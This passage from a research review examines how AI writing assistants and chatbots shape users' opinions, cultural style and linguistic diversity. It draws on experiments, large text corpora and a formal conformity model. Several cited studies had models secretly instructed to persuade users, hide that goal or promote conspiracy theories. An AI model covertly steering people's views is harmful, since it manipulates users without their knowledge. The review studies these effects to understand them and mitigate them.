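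The second experiment measured the opinions of 1,097 people weeks before they wrote. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of felonies, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. Those who received suggestions moved from their earlier positions toward the AI's, while those who wrote alone did not. Most users called the AI reasonable and balanced and denied that it had influenced their thinking or arguments.

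The researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither approach reduced the shift. Williams-Ceci told PsyPost that the team was "very surprised" because similar warnings had helped people resist misinformation.

The failure gives a clue about how the suggestions change opinions. Williams-Ceci listed three explanations that the experiments could not separate:

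- **Cognitive dissonance:** people adjust their stated opinion to match what they have written.
- **Self-perception:** people infer their opinion from what they have written, as in Daryl Bem's theory.
- **Biased scanning:** writing about one side's arguments makes them easier to remember when a survey question comes up.

A warning should help if either of the first two explanations is right, because it lets people attribute what they wrote to the software. It would do less to counter arguments already fresh in their minds, so the result fits biased scanning somewhat better, unless people who had read the warning still felt that every sentence was their own choice.

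### Warnings about chatbots

Warnings have worked better in conversations with chatbots. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a model set up to change their minds. Before the conversation, some read a short notice saying that developers or users can prompt language models to persuade, and that the models may present information selectively. Across two experiments, warnings cut the change in opinion by 48%. Trust in AI did not fall significantly, and also telling participants which side the model would argue for made no detectable difference.

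Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested which information matters. They had 1,500 British adults talk with a chatbot that argued for a policy on behalf of a campaign. Some people saw no notice, some saw a prominent "AI-generated" label, and others saw the label plus the chatbot's instructions, which included persuading them with facts and hiding that goal.

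| Study | Tool | What people learned | Effect on the opinion shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues, as reported by Dolan | Inline suggestions | The suggestions are biased | No reduction |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbot | Models can be set to persuade | 48% smaller |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chatbot | The content is AI-generated | No meaningful change (12.6 to 13.1 points) |
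| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | Chatbot | The AI label plus the persuasive goal and instructions | About half as large (12.6 to 6.3 points) |

People learned little from the AI label because nearly all of them, including those who had seen no label, already knew they were talking to an AI. Since August 2026, the European Union has required chatbot providers to disclose this to users. People using a writing assistant usually know that its suggestions come from software too, but they can't tell from that which way the suggestions lean.

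Chance may explain part of the difference between the writing and chatbot results. In Orchinik and Rand's second experiment, with 1,216 people, the general warning's effect fell just short of significance (p = 0.053). The second writing experiment was slightly smaller, so it could have missed a modest benefit. But Williams-Ceci said that neither approach "made any dent", which suggests the effects there weren't close to significant.

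A difference between the tools could also matter. A person who has read a warning can discount a chatbot's argument because it stays separate from their own writing, whereas a suggestion they accept becomes part of their essay. Williams-Ceci wonders whether a warning has to appear next to each biased suggestion, while the person is deciding whether to use it.

A debriefing may also fail because it identifies the bias without answering the arguments. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that later corrections reversed the effect of a chatbot that had argued for conspiracy theories. A correction can replace a false claim with a true one, but a one-sided essay about the death penalty may contain no false claims to correct.

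### Judging ideas instead of finding them

*Reactive Writers* proposes an explanation of how suggestions affect writers, based on its 19 interviews and the 2023 sessions. In traditional theories, writers search their memory for what they know about a subject, put those ideas into words, and then judge the result. Bhat and colleagues argue that inline suggestions move the judging earlier, so that writers ask whether they agree with the sentence on the screen instead of asking what they think. The researchers call this reactive writing and divide it into three steps.

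Suggestions first distract writers from their own thoughts. The assistant made a suggestion when a writer had stopped typing for about two seconds, which is often when writers are thinking. One participant recalled pausing to compose the next thought when a sentence appeared: "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence."

The logs from the 2023 experiment fit this account. People with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% sooner than unaided writers. They had suggestions on their screens for about 110 seconds per session. Based on when unaided writers paused, the researchers calculated that the same tool would have shown them suggestions for only 72 seconds. They attribute the extra time, about 40 seconds, to evaluating suggestions. Some of it may have been spent waiting or pressing Tab, because the suggestions appeared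 letter by letter and people accepted them one word at a time.

The tool's design probably affects this step. The Indians and Americans who wrote with GPT-4o saved far more time, and they almost immediately typed past most of the suggestions they rejected. Whole sentences that appear slowly may be harder to ignore.

In the second step, writers decide whether to include the suggestion. Many participants accepted anything they broadly agreed with, even if they would not have thought of it. One had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media but accepted critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong". Participants were also more likely to accept fluently worded suggestions, and some took the fluency as a sign of expertise.

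Writers who check only whether they agree with each sentence have little protection against a biased selection of suggestions. A writer might believe five good things and five bad things about social media. If the assistant suggests only the bad things, the writer can agree with every sentence and still end up with a one-sided post. The same could happen in a personal introduction if every suggestion is true but about work, since the writer may never see a reason to object.

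In the third step, writers make the suggestion their own by shortening it, changing a word or adding a personal example, but they usually keep the main idea. One participant deleted "overall" from "overall, social media is good for society" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms, then added personal experiences to support the remaining claim. Psychologists have found that people are more easily persuaded by arguments they develop themselves, so this step could help explain why opinions change.

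In the logs, the subjects of the posts closely followed those of the suggestions. Addiction and distraction accounted for 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' posts. Across all 20 topics and both assistants, a topic's share of the suggestions explained 85% of the variation in its share of the finished text and 51% of the variation in its share of the words people typed themselves. Like the word counts from the same sessions, these correlations probably overstate the assistants' influence.

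Participants generally felt in control because they could reject or change anything. One said the AI had not influenced their writing, "because in the end I chose not to use some of its suggestions", although the assistant had determined which ideas they could choose from. Another participant recognized that they had moved away from a neutral position and "was fine with it".

The interviews are limited evidence of what people were thinking, because asking them what each suggestion had made them think may have encouraged them to credit the suggestions with more influence. Three of the 19 people interviewed mostly found the assistant intrusive, and one of those three typed fast to keep it from interrupting. All 19 lived in the United States or Britain and used a deliberately biased assistant. An ordinary assistant might interrupt people just as much without pushing them in one direction.

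### People who noticed and were satisfied

Abdulhai and colleagues found in their editing test that models changed students' conclusions even when asked only to correct grammar. In another experiment, they asked 100 Americans to write a new essay answering the question "Does money lead to happiness?" and randomly gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini, to use however they liked. Twenty-eight of the 55 generated less than 40% of their essay with it, including 12 who refused to generate any. The other 27 relied on it heavily.

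Heavy users of AI said their essays were less creative and less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI said of theirs. The difference was very large for voice (d of about 1.4) and moderate for creativity (about 0.5), as calculated from the published statistics. Yet heavy users were about as satisfied with their essays as people who wrote without AI. The groups were so small that the experiment could have missed a modest drop in satisfaction, but not one close in size to the difference in voice.

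This is the clearest evidence that people can notice an effect and accept it. A full draft from a chatbot may be easier to recognize as someone else's writing than a few words suggested at the cursor. Lighter users rated their essays much as unaided writers did.

People may notice that AI has changed their voice without noticing that it has changed their argument. When GPT-4o classified essays on whether money brings happiness, heavy users' essays were 69% more likely than unaided ones to take no side. The researchers conclude that the AI essays failed to express people's real opinions. But heavy users chose to rely on the tool, so another possible explanation is that people without a firm opinion were more willing to let it write. Heavy users' ratings of voice don't show whether they realized that their essays had become more neutral.

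The grammar test also can't show whether writers notice the AI's changes, because the students had no chance to object to them. In the political writing experiment by Röttger and colleagues, writers did see the AI's versions and left most of them unedited, even though readers judged them differently. But writers may have left a paragraph unedited because they missed the change, liked it, or didn't think it worth fixing.

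### Eight weeks of covert argument

If people don't notice that a tool is slanted, small effects might add up over months of use. The longest test found very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. For some, it secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. Others had an ordinary chatbot, and some of them also had one openly persuasive conversation.

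Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, or 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy, while one open conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably exaggerate the danger, because chatbots can't force people into such conversations.

The 2023 writing experiment found an effect about six times as large as the covert one (d of about 0.2), after participants wrote a single short post. All of them had to write about the subject, saw one-sided text throughout and gave their opinion soon afterwards. In daily life, a person might go weeks without writing about a given policy. The large shifts in the writing experiments therefore show what a biased assistant can do when the subject comes up, but are much weaker evidence of its effect over a year.

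They also don't show how long the effect lasts. Dolan notes that the new writing experiments measured only short-term effects. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that 36% to 42% of the immediate change in opinion from conversations with GPT-4o remained a month later.

Another reason for caution is that the models in these experiments were deliberately biased. In *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025), a model told to argue for one side changed people's opinions, but the same kind of conversation without that instruction had no significant effect. An ordinary writing assistant has defaults but isn't told to argue for a side, so its effect on opinions may be much smaller than these experiments suggest.

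These results are less reassuring about cultural style. Political subjects may rarely come up, but almost every email needs a greeting and a level of politeness, so an AI's default style can apply many times a day. Suggestions can also change a text without changing the writer's opinions. For example, a Japanese employee who sends an unusually blunt email may still think that bluntness is rude.

### Awareness of cultural defaults

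Researchers often apply the findings on awareness to culture and self-presentation, but the direct evidence comes mainly from studies of opinions. The introduction to *Reactive Writers* says that several effects of writing assistants, including changes in how people present themselves, often happen without the writer's awareness. The only source it cites for this claim about awareness is the 2023 experiment on opinions about social media.

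Whether people notice a cultural lean must therefore mostly be inferred. An Indian writer who sees Christmas suggested as a favourite festival is in a similar position to someone whose assistant opposed their opinion, and so has a better chance of noticing the lean than an American. The Indians who passed over the first celebrity GPT-4o offered clearly saw that it was not their choice, but they may not have realized that the tool usually offers Western suggestions first. A lean in style should be harder to notice, because a phrase like "rich flavors and spices" is true of biryani.

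A biased choice of topics may also be hard to notice because writers see only their own suggestions. In the 2023 experiment on self-introductions, people who kept seeing sentences about work could not compare them with the sentences about hobbies that others saw.

Many of the email writers in the 2021 study by Buschek and colleagues did notice an effect on their wording. But the researchers asked about wording in general, so the answers don't show whether people realize their writing has moved toward another culture's norm. The claim that people usually don't notice this shift still depends on the opinion studies.

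Researchers have more direct evidence on whether people mind these changes. Many Japanese and American employees were comfortable with drafts in the other culture's style, while the Black Americans interviewed about AI writing tools were hurt by the corrections to their language. Reactions seem to depend on what the tool changes and whether the writer feels corrected.

It is uncertain whether the chatbot warnings would work for cultural defaults. The most informative notice told people that a campaign had instructed the chatbot to persuade them and hide its purpose. But GPT-4o suggests Christmas first without being instructed to promote it. An accurate notice could say only that the suggestions may favor American culture, which is closer to the bias warning that failed in the writing experiment.

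In Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, Mor Naaman, who co-authored both the opinion experiments and the India and US experiments, calls the influence of slanted suggestions "the subtlest of manipulations". The article adds that this influence may not matter much in a banal email. That is reasonable for political opinions, but the Japanese and American employees' politeness changed most visibly in ordinary work emails.

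## 2025 to 2026: Evidence from large collections of text and a model of the long run

Most research on writing suggestions consists of experiments in which people write at a researcher's request. If the same effects occur in daily life, published writing should have become more alike since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, looked for this change in three large collections of text and had AI models rewrite older texts. They used more than 880,000 texts from seven datasets. *Nature Human Behaviour* published the study in August 2026.

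### Stories, news articles and research abstracts

The three collections are 318,490 stories from a Reddit fiction forum, 379,583 local news articles from the American site Patch, and 80,238 abstracts of computer science papers. All start in January 2018. The Patch articles run to November 2023 and the others to November 2024.

The researchers scored each text's complexity with five measures, including the variety of its vocabulary, the words it uses only once, and the average distance between grammatically linked words. For each month, they calculated the variance of the scores across texts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For example, three texts scoring 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.0067. If the lowest and highest scores moved halfway to the middle one, the variance would fall to 0.0017.

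To test whether ChatGPT's arrival changed the trend, they fitted this formula to each collection:

variance = a + b₁ × time + b₂ × after + b₃ × time since launch

"After" is 0 before the launch and 1 from then on. The coefficient b₁ is the trend before the launch, b₂ is any jump at the launch, and b₃ is any change in the trend afterward.

They also estimated how many texts AI had written each month, using Binoculars, a detector that flags text that is unusually predictable to a language model. They then used a Granger test to check whether adding earlier AI use forecast the variance better than the variance's past values alone.

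| Texts | Trend before launch | Jump at launch | Change in trend afterwards | Did earlier AI use help the forecast? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research abstracts | Falling | None clear | Steeper fall | Yes (p = 0.036) |
| Reddit stories | None clear | None clear | Began to fall | Yes (p = 0.002) |
| Patch articles | Rising slightly | Sharp drop | Began to fall (p = 0.049) | No (p = 0.114) |

Variety declined in all three collections after ChatGPT's launch. The formula accounts for causes that were already at work, which matters most for the abstracts because their variety was falling before then. After the launch, it fell nearly three times as fast.

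The formula cannot separate ChatGPT's effect from the effects of anything else that changed at about the same time. Half of the abstracts' subject matter is computational linguistics, a field that ChatGPT transformed. If many researchers switched to studying chatbots, their abstracts could have become more alike even if they wrote every word themselves. The study has no comparison series, such as posts from a forum that kept AI text out, which would help separate these effects. The researchers also did not preregister their analysis.

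The Patch result is especially hard to attribute to AI. People adopted ChatGPT gradually, so a sharp drop at its launch looks more like a change at Patch, perhaps in who was writing for it. Sourati and colleagues suggest that editorial standards may explain why AI use did not predict the variance of news articles.

The Reddit forecast is fragile too. It used the previous 20 months of both series, which left 62 months for estimating 41 parameters. Of those 62 months, 38 came before ChatGPT, when most of what the detector flagged must have been false positives. The Granger test also measures only whether the forecast improves, not whether more AI use goes with less variety. The three series are consistent with AI making published writing more uniform, but they cannot show how much of the decline in variety it caused.

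### How much variety a rewrite removes

The study's most quoted figure, a 21% to 50% fall in variance, comes from the rewriting test and does not describe a change in actual writing on Reddit or elsewhere. In that test, the researchers had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 Reddit stories and 1,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, using neutral instructions such as "Rephrase the following text".

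The main results cover 12 combinations of two instructions, three models and both kinds of text. Variance fell significantly in ten of them. It rose by 23% in one of the other two, where Llama 3 improved the grammar of the abstracts. Because variance uses squared distances, a fall of 21% to 50% means the typical distance from the average shrank by about 11% to 29%.

These figures apply when one model rewrites everything. Suppose instead that people use AI to rewrite 20% of a forum's stories, and that this cuts the variance among those stories by 25%. The variance across the whole forum would fall by only 5%. If the rewritten stories also differed from the rest by half a standard deviation on average, it would fall by about 1%, because the difference between the two groups adds variance. Stories written with AI can therefore become much more alike while the variance across the forum barely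 changes.

The rewrites seemed to keep the original meaning, with 87% scoring above 0.95 in cosine similarity. But a rewrite can score that high and still reverse the original's conclusion. Abdulhai and colleagues found such a reversal in a student's essay after a grammar correction.

### Guessing who wrote a text

Sourati and colleagues then asked whether rewriting hides who the writer is. They used writing by people whose traits were on record: student essays paired with personality tests, Facebook posts with questionnaires on moral values, reactions to news articles with empathy tests, and speeches by 710 members of the US Congress. They trained classifiers on the original texts and tested them on both the originals and the rewrites. The scores are F1, where higher is better.

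| Trait | Original | Rewritten | Random guessing | Share of the lead over guessing lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 0.351 | 0.260 | 0.244 | 85% |
| Moral values | 0.640 | 0.578 | 0.521 | 52% |
| Empathy | 0.657 | 0.603 | 0.541 | 47% |
| Political party | 0.664 | 0.591 | 0.490 | 42% |
| Personality | 0.658 | 0.602 | 0.514 | 39% |
| Gender | 0.694 | 0.623 | 0.495 | 36% |

The researchers describe the loss as about six points on average. Rewriting removed between a third and most of the classifiers' small lead over guessing, as shown in the last column, which is calculated from the published scores.

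Part of the loss may come from the rewritten text being unlike the classifiers' training data, as with the rewritten research abstracts. The test shows that existing tools work less well on rewritten text, but it doesn't prove that the clues are gone.

A separate analysis, which used no classifiers, checked whether well-known links between words and traits survived rewriting. It counted a link as lost if it was no longer statistically significant. Some links weakened considerably. Men used fewer negative-emotion words than women in the originals (d = 0.25), and the difference shrank to 0.09 in the rewrites. Others barely changed. The correlation between pronouns and extraversion counted as lost after falling from 0.064 to 0.055. Links between religious words and valuing purity, and between negative emotion and neuroticism, survived intact.

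The study also found that the models amplified some groups' patterns. After GPT-3.5 rewrote a text, classifiers more often attributed it to someone older, male or a Democrat, and to someone with stronger moral concerns and less empathy. The shifts toward older writers and Democrats were large (d above 1).

The labels for age, party and gender are all based on congressional speeches, some from the 1870s, so they are weak evidence of whether GPT-3.5 writes like a present-day Democrat. Human readers may also form a different impression. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, readers found the writers of AI-assisted paragraphs friendlier. The study didn't measure nationality or culture, so it can't show whether rewriting moves people toward American or Western norms.

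### Combining the experiments

The rewriting test left out the writers, who might have rejected some of the changes. In *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026) pooled 19 studies in which people made their own choices. The studies compared people using generative AI with people working alone and measured how similar the resulting ideas, designs or texts were. Their shorter conference paper, *Generative AI Makes Creative Output More Homogeneous* (2026), reports an average effect of d = 0.334, which is fairly small and about the size that Agarwal and colleagues found within each country.

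The 19 studies supplied 61 effect sizes because many measured similarity in several ways. Results from the same study tend to be similar, so de Rooij and Biskjaer used a three-level model, which separates differences within studies from differences between them. They also found no sign that unpublished null results explain the effect. Any flaws in the studies, such as treating overlapping pairs of texts as independent, still carry over into the meta-analysis.

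Homogenization was strongest when people had to solve a defined problem, such as improving public transport, and weaker in open-ended tasks, such as listing uses for a paperclip. Similarly, in the India and US experiment, requests for leave lost more signs of the writer's country than descriptions of food and festivals did, although that result concerns style as well as ideas.

Dolan (2026), in *Real-world evidence shows generative AI is making human creative output more uniform*, reports a small but significant drop in the variety of published essays and artworks after AI tools spread. People also kept producing more similar ideas in later tasks, after they had stopped using AI. Both findings come from only a few studies, and de Rooij and Biskjaer call the evidence for this lasting effect preliminary.

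These results concern convergence only, so they don't show whether writers moved toward an American norm.

### AI-typical words in 34 languages

Juzek (2026), in *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages*, looked for a more specific trace of AI: the words it overuses. Juzek took up to 100,000 news sentences from 2020 and 2021 in each language, cut each in half, and had GPT-4.1-mini continue from the first half. The real second half showed what a journalist had written in the same place. Each word then received a score:

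score = log [(model's count + ½) ÷ (journalists' count + ½)]

Adding 0.5 to each count prevents division by zero when journalists never used a word. In English, "emphasize" appeared in 5,180 of the model's continuations and 16 of the journalists'. The ratio is 5,180.5 ÷ 16.5, or about 314, and its natural logarithm is 5.75.

Words for similar concepts topped the lists in unrelated languages. Verbs meaning "emphasize" or "highlight" were among the 200 most overused words in 24 of the 34 languages, and adjectives meaning "innovative" in 18. Juzek suggests that models may learn a preference for certain words mostly from English text or English-speaking raters and carry it over to words with similar meanings in other languages.

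The frequency of the 20 most overused words in each language then rose in real news by an average of 15.1% between 2020–2021 and 2023–2024, while that of comparison words fell by 4.5%. The frequency of the overused words rose by 88.9% in Romanian, 70.8% in German and 25.5% in English, but fell by 33.2% in Persian and 29.9% in Japanese.

In all, 26 languages showed a rise and eight a fall. All 34 changes were statistically significant, but this means little because even tiny changes can be significant with billions of words. The count of languages is more informative. If rises and falls were equally likely and the languages were independent, 26 or more would show a rise about 0.15% of the time. The languages are not entirely independent, because newspapers everywhere cover the same wars and elections.

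They also all cover AI, which could by itself make "innovative" more common. Many of the words were already becoming slightly more frequent before ChatGPT, much as traces of authors' first languages were already fading from research abstracts. The mix of news sites in the collection changes from year to year, and the collection lacks the information Juzek would need to adjust for this. The word lists also depend on the model. In English, Claude Haiku's preferences correlated with GPT's at 0.85, but Gemini's correlated with GPT's at only 0.46.

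Four of the top ten words on the English list are "emphasize", "revolutionize", "revitalize" and "personalize", which British newspapers usually spell with "-ise". The apparent preference for certain words may therefore partly reflect a national norm, American spelling. Juzek does not pursue this possibility.

Juzek warns that this doesn't mean languages are becoming more similar overall. The words are rare, so a 15% rise in how often one appears changes very little of what people read.

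### A model of repeated use

None of these collections can show where years of AI use might lead. Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026), in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use*, approach that question with mathematics. Their model describes a writer's style by how often the writer uses each of several forms. With a single form, such as opening an email with "Hi", the update rule is:

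next use = (1 − α) × current use + α × [(1 − λ) × preferred use + λ × AI's use]

The writer's habits change at speed α. Conformity, λ, is the weight the writer gives to the AI's habits over their own preference. When λ is 0, the writer ignores the AI, and when λ is 1, the writer ends up copying it.

In an invented example, Anna prefers to use "Hi" in 90% of her emails and Bala in 30% of his. Both have a conformity of 0.8, and the AI they share uses "Hi" 90% of the time. If α is 0.25, Bala's use rises from 30% to 42%, then to 51% and 58%, in ever smaller steps. He stops when his current use equals the part in square brackets:

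- Anna: 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 90 = 90%
- Bala: 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 90 = 78%

The gap between them has shrunk from 60 points to 12, and Bala has done all the moving.

Now suppose the developer keeps retraining the AI on equal amounts of both writers' text. The AI's rate of using "Hi", q, settles at the average rate in their writing. Their average preference is 60%, so q = 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × q, which gives q = 60%. Anna then ends at 0.2 × 90 + 0.8 × 60 = 66%, and Bala at 54%. The norm has moved 30 points toward Bala, but the gap between the writers is still 12 points. The AI adds the same amount to both writers' rates, so the gap depends only on the 60-point difference between their preferences, multiplied by 0.2.

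The same formulas show what happens if the AI learns mostly from one writer, or if one of them conforms more.

| AI model | AI ends at | Anna | Bala | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never retrained | 90% | 90% | 78% | 12 |
| Retrained on both equally | 60% | 66% | 54% | 12 |
| Retrained, with 90% of the text from Anna | 84% | 85.2% | 73.2% | 12 |
| Retrained on both equally, but Anna's conformity is 0.5 and Bala's 0.9 | 80% | 85% | 75% | 10 |

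These cases complicate the feedback-loop argument that Agarwal and colleagues make about Western norms and that Sourati and colleagues make in their review of homogenization. In this model, retraining alone does not strengthen the majority's norm, and it weakens that norm when the AI learns equally from two equally stubborn writers.

The loop favours Anna if most of the training text comes from people like her. It also favours her if people like Bala rely more on the AI, because those who conform least have the most influence on where the norm settles. Both conditions are plausible. English dominates the web, and in two experiments Indians took more of their text from GPT-4o than Americans did, although using more suggestions is not quite the same as having a higher λ.

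The constant 12-point gap depends on writers conforming equally. Thejaswi and colleagues also simulated 100 writers whose conformity varied, and in that simulation a retrained model left less diversity than a fixed one. They warn that which model leaves less diversity depends on the settings. It can also depend on how diversity is measured. Their main measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is more sensitive to differences near 0% and 100%, so it rates 90% and 78% as about 1.8 times as far apart as 66% and 54%. If each writer had a personal AI that learned partly from their own text, the gap would be wider than 12 points.

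The model's most important assumption is that preferences never change. Anna and Bala stay 12 points apart forever because their original preferences keep pulling them back. If Bala came to prefer the style he had been writing in, as self-perception theory suggests he might, the gap would shrink again, from 12 points to 2.4. Nobody has estimated α, λ or the stability of preferences from real writers, so the model shows what follows from its assumptions but does not forecast how similar people's writing will become.

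### Why people may conform more than is good for everyone

Thejaswi and colleagues also let writers choose their conformity. Each weighs three things: the reward for being easy to read and sounding polished (b), the cost of departing from their own style (c), and the value of standing out from others (θ). If all writers are alike in these respects and b is more than twice θ, the results are:

best choice for each writer: λ = (b − θ) ÷ (b − θ + c)

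best level for all writers: λ = (b − 2θ) ÷ (b − 2θ + c)

With b = 6, c = 1 and θ = 2, each writer chooses 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8, but all of them would be better off if they all chose 2 ÷ 3, or about 0.67. Each would then keep a third of what makes their style distinctive instead of a fifth.

The second formula subtracts θ twice because a writer who moves toward the norm becomes less distinct from everyone else, and everyone else becomes less distinct from that writer. The writer considers the first loss but has no reason to consider the second, which economists call an externality. Writers who refuse to conform also suffer the second loss, because the people they stand out from are still moving closer to the norm.

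This result holds only if θ is above zero. If people don't value standing out, conformity does the group no extra harm, and in the model it counts as useful standardization. It is unclear whether people care about standing out in an ordinary work email, and the answer is probably different for a dating profile.

It also relies on what the paper calls orthogonal signatures, meaning that each writer departs from the norm in a different direction. Writers who share a culture often depart in the same direction. If two Indian colleagues both write "do the needful" and one starts using it less, that move toward standard English makes the two less alike. In the model, the colleague who keeps the phrase gains. Thejaswi and colleagues acknowledge that the externality can reverse in this way. In real life, the colleague who keeps the phrase might feel more alone. The model has no term for wanting to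 sound like one's own group, which may be what matters most when a cultural convention disappears.

A third assumption is that only the writer benefits from clarity, and that this benefit depends only on distance from the norm. But a convention often becomes more useful as more people adopt it, and readers benefit from clear writing too. If those benefits are large, people might conform too little. Thejaswi and colleagues count only readers' enjoyment of variety, which strengthens the case against conformity.

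### Useful standards or lost variety?

The disagreement over value arises partly because shared conventions are useful. Thejaswi and colleagues say they reduce errors and make a text easier to follow and judge. Sourati and colleagues accept in their review that AI help can make communication more efficient and more positive in tone. De Rooij and Biskjaer stress that one person's work can improve while becoming more like other people's, so they describe a reorganization of creative diversity rather than a loss of creativity.

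In the Reddit stories, news articles and abstracts, the average complexity score rose while the variance of the scores fell. The variance could have fallen because clumsy texts improved, which may be good news, or because unusual texts became more ordinary. The published analysis does not examine the two ends of the scale separately, and doing so would resolve more of the disagreement than measuring the overall variance again.

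Languages and cultures have also always changed. Global communication was reducing linguistic variety long before chatbots, as the review notes, and few people would want to freeze English as it was in 2022. But according to the review, communities used to create new differences as old ones faded, and a system that offers everyone the same phrases may keep new ones from taking hold. This is still a conjecture. If it is right, new slang and local styles should appear more slowly, but none of the studies measured that.

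The review also argues that the burden of a common standard can fall unfairly. Everyone would share it if they all moved toward a neutral middle, but when the norm already belongs to one group, the others bear nearly all of it, as Bala does when the AI is never retrained. The gain in clarity may still be worth it to him, though Anna bears none of the burden.

The loss of information about writers is just as hard to judge. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release about the study, warns that language-based assessments in psychology, mental healthcare and recruitment could become less reliable. Researchers use word choice to look for signs of depression and dementia, and those signs may no longer appear in a patient's messages if they all pass through a chatbot.

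Sourati and colleagues call these clues double-edged, because they also help with surveillance and discrimination. A job applicant may be glad that an employer can't guess their age or politics from a cover letter. For self-presentation, much depends on whether the writer chose to remove the clues. Some people ask an AI to hide their background, but someone who wanted only better grammar may lose the same clues unintentionally, and the reader may form a new, mistaken impression instead.

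## 2025 to 2026: Changes to the tools that have been tested

Warnings did not stop a biased assistant from shifting writers' opinions, and models asked to keep a writer's voice still made most of the same changes. Researchers have also tried changing other parts of the tool: what the writer sees, how many assistants give advice, what the tool remembers, where the model comes from, and which way its suggestions lean. Only the test of where the model comes from involved cultural differences. It matched the model's culture to the user's, and it measured creative problem-solving rather than writing style. None of the experiments asked people to write a profile, bio or application essay.

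### Showing writers how much they borrow

One way to help people notice a tool's influence is to display a measure of it while they write. Before building such a display, Vitor Welzel and Nicholas Vincent tested which of two kinds of help influences writers more. For *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, they had 47 people complete two tasks about a short story by O. Henry. Participants judged a character's decision, for which the AI's help was a complete answer, and retold the ending from another character's point of view, for which the help was a five-point outline. Each person had help with only one task.

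The researchers measured shared wording as:

word overlap = distinct words in both texts ÷ distinct words in either text

Overlap is the share of distinct words across two texts that appear in both. "The old friend" and "the old promise" share two of four distinct words, so they score 0.5. Seeing the complete answer raised the overlap between a person's text and the AI's from 0.104 to 0.128, a large effect (d = 0.90). Seeing the outline raised it from 0.082 to 0.087 (d = 0.16), which could be due to chance. Welzel and Vincent suggest that changing the form of help may do more than adding warnings.

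Only the retelling task came with an outline, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the form of help from the effect of the task. Word overlap also doesn't measure ideas that people borrow and reword. About equal numbers of people saw the outline and the complete answer, but 22 said they had used the outline and only 15 said they had used the complete answer. An outline may not change the wording but still affect what people write about. If so, outlines would be a poor remedy for self-introductions, where one that begins with "your job" could change the topic.

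Their display is a text editor with a sidebar. Writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars in the sidebar rise or fall as the draft becomes more or less like it. Four students tried it while writing three paragraphs on a topic they chose. One noticed that a bar "jumped up right when I copied and pasted something", and another tried to push the bars down. But a third said of the AI, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel."

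This trial had four students and no comparison group, so it can't show whether the display changes what people write. It also wouldn't detect most cultural shifts, because the bars measure closeness to the AI's text, not movement toward any group's norm. For example, replacing "Respected Sir" with "Hi" in a 100-word email barely changes the overlap. Welzel and Vincent worry that such displays could lead people to treat low similarity as good writing.

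### Two assistants with different roles

In *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance*, Kumar, Vincentius and colleagues (2026) tested whether, if one assistant leads everyone to the same ideas, adding a second might lead some people to different ones. The 247 participants, in the United States and Britain, each wrote an argumentative essay and a creative one. Some worked alone, some had one assistant (either Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.2), and the rest had both models, each with its own role. For argumentative essays, one model raised counterarguments while the other checked logic and evidence. For creative pieces, one encouraged imagination while the other gave feedback on structure. The assistants commented on drafts in at most 50 words at a time.

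To compare ideas instead of wording, the researchers had a language model extract three to five key points from each essay. They then calculated the average cosine similarity between different people's points on the same question.

| Assistance | Similarity of ideas | Gain in essay quality over no AI (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.735 | – |
| One assistant | 0.748 | 0.33 |
| Two assistants | 0.737 | 0.23 |

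The researchers then shuffled the essays between groups 1,000 times and counted how often the shuffled groups differed as much as the real ones. Shuffling whole essays avoids treating every pair of texts as separate evidence, the mistake that made the India and US results look too certain. Using one assistant made ideas significantly more alike than using none (p = 0.033). The difference between one assistant and two fell just short of significance (p = 0.065), so the claim that two assistants preserved more variety than one is promising but not established.

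It is also unclear what made the difference, if there was one. The pair had more assistants, a mix of companies and specialized roles, all at once. A single assistant told to raise counterarguments might have worked as well. Spreading people across different models doesn't seem to be enough, because the one-assistant group was split between Claude and ChatGPT and its ideas still became more alike.

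People found the two assistants together less helpful than a single assistant, and more often felt overwhelmed or confused when using both. One wrote that the pop-up suggestions were "a bit distracting" and left them "less sure about my direction".

The experiment did not compare cultures. A second assistant can widen a writer's choices only if its defaults differ from the first one's. For example, GPT-4o and the Indian model Sarvam-M would both have suggested pizza to an Indian writer using the two together.

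### Learning the writer's own style

A tool could also start from the writer's habits instead of the model's. For *PersonaMail*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people write difficult emails with existing AI tools. One participant complained about always having to replace the models' usual opening, "I hope this message finds you well", with their own greeting, and said that no tool saves the change.

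The researchers then built an email tool, PersonaMail, that works in four steps:

1. The user states the purpose of the email and answers questions about the situation, such as how well they know the recipient and who has more power.
2. The tool writes a draft and divides it into parts, such as the greeting, the reason and the closing.
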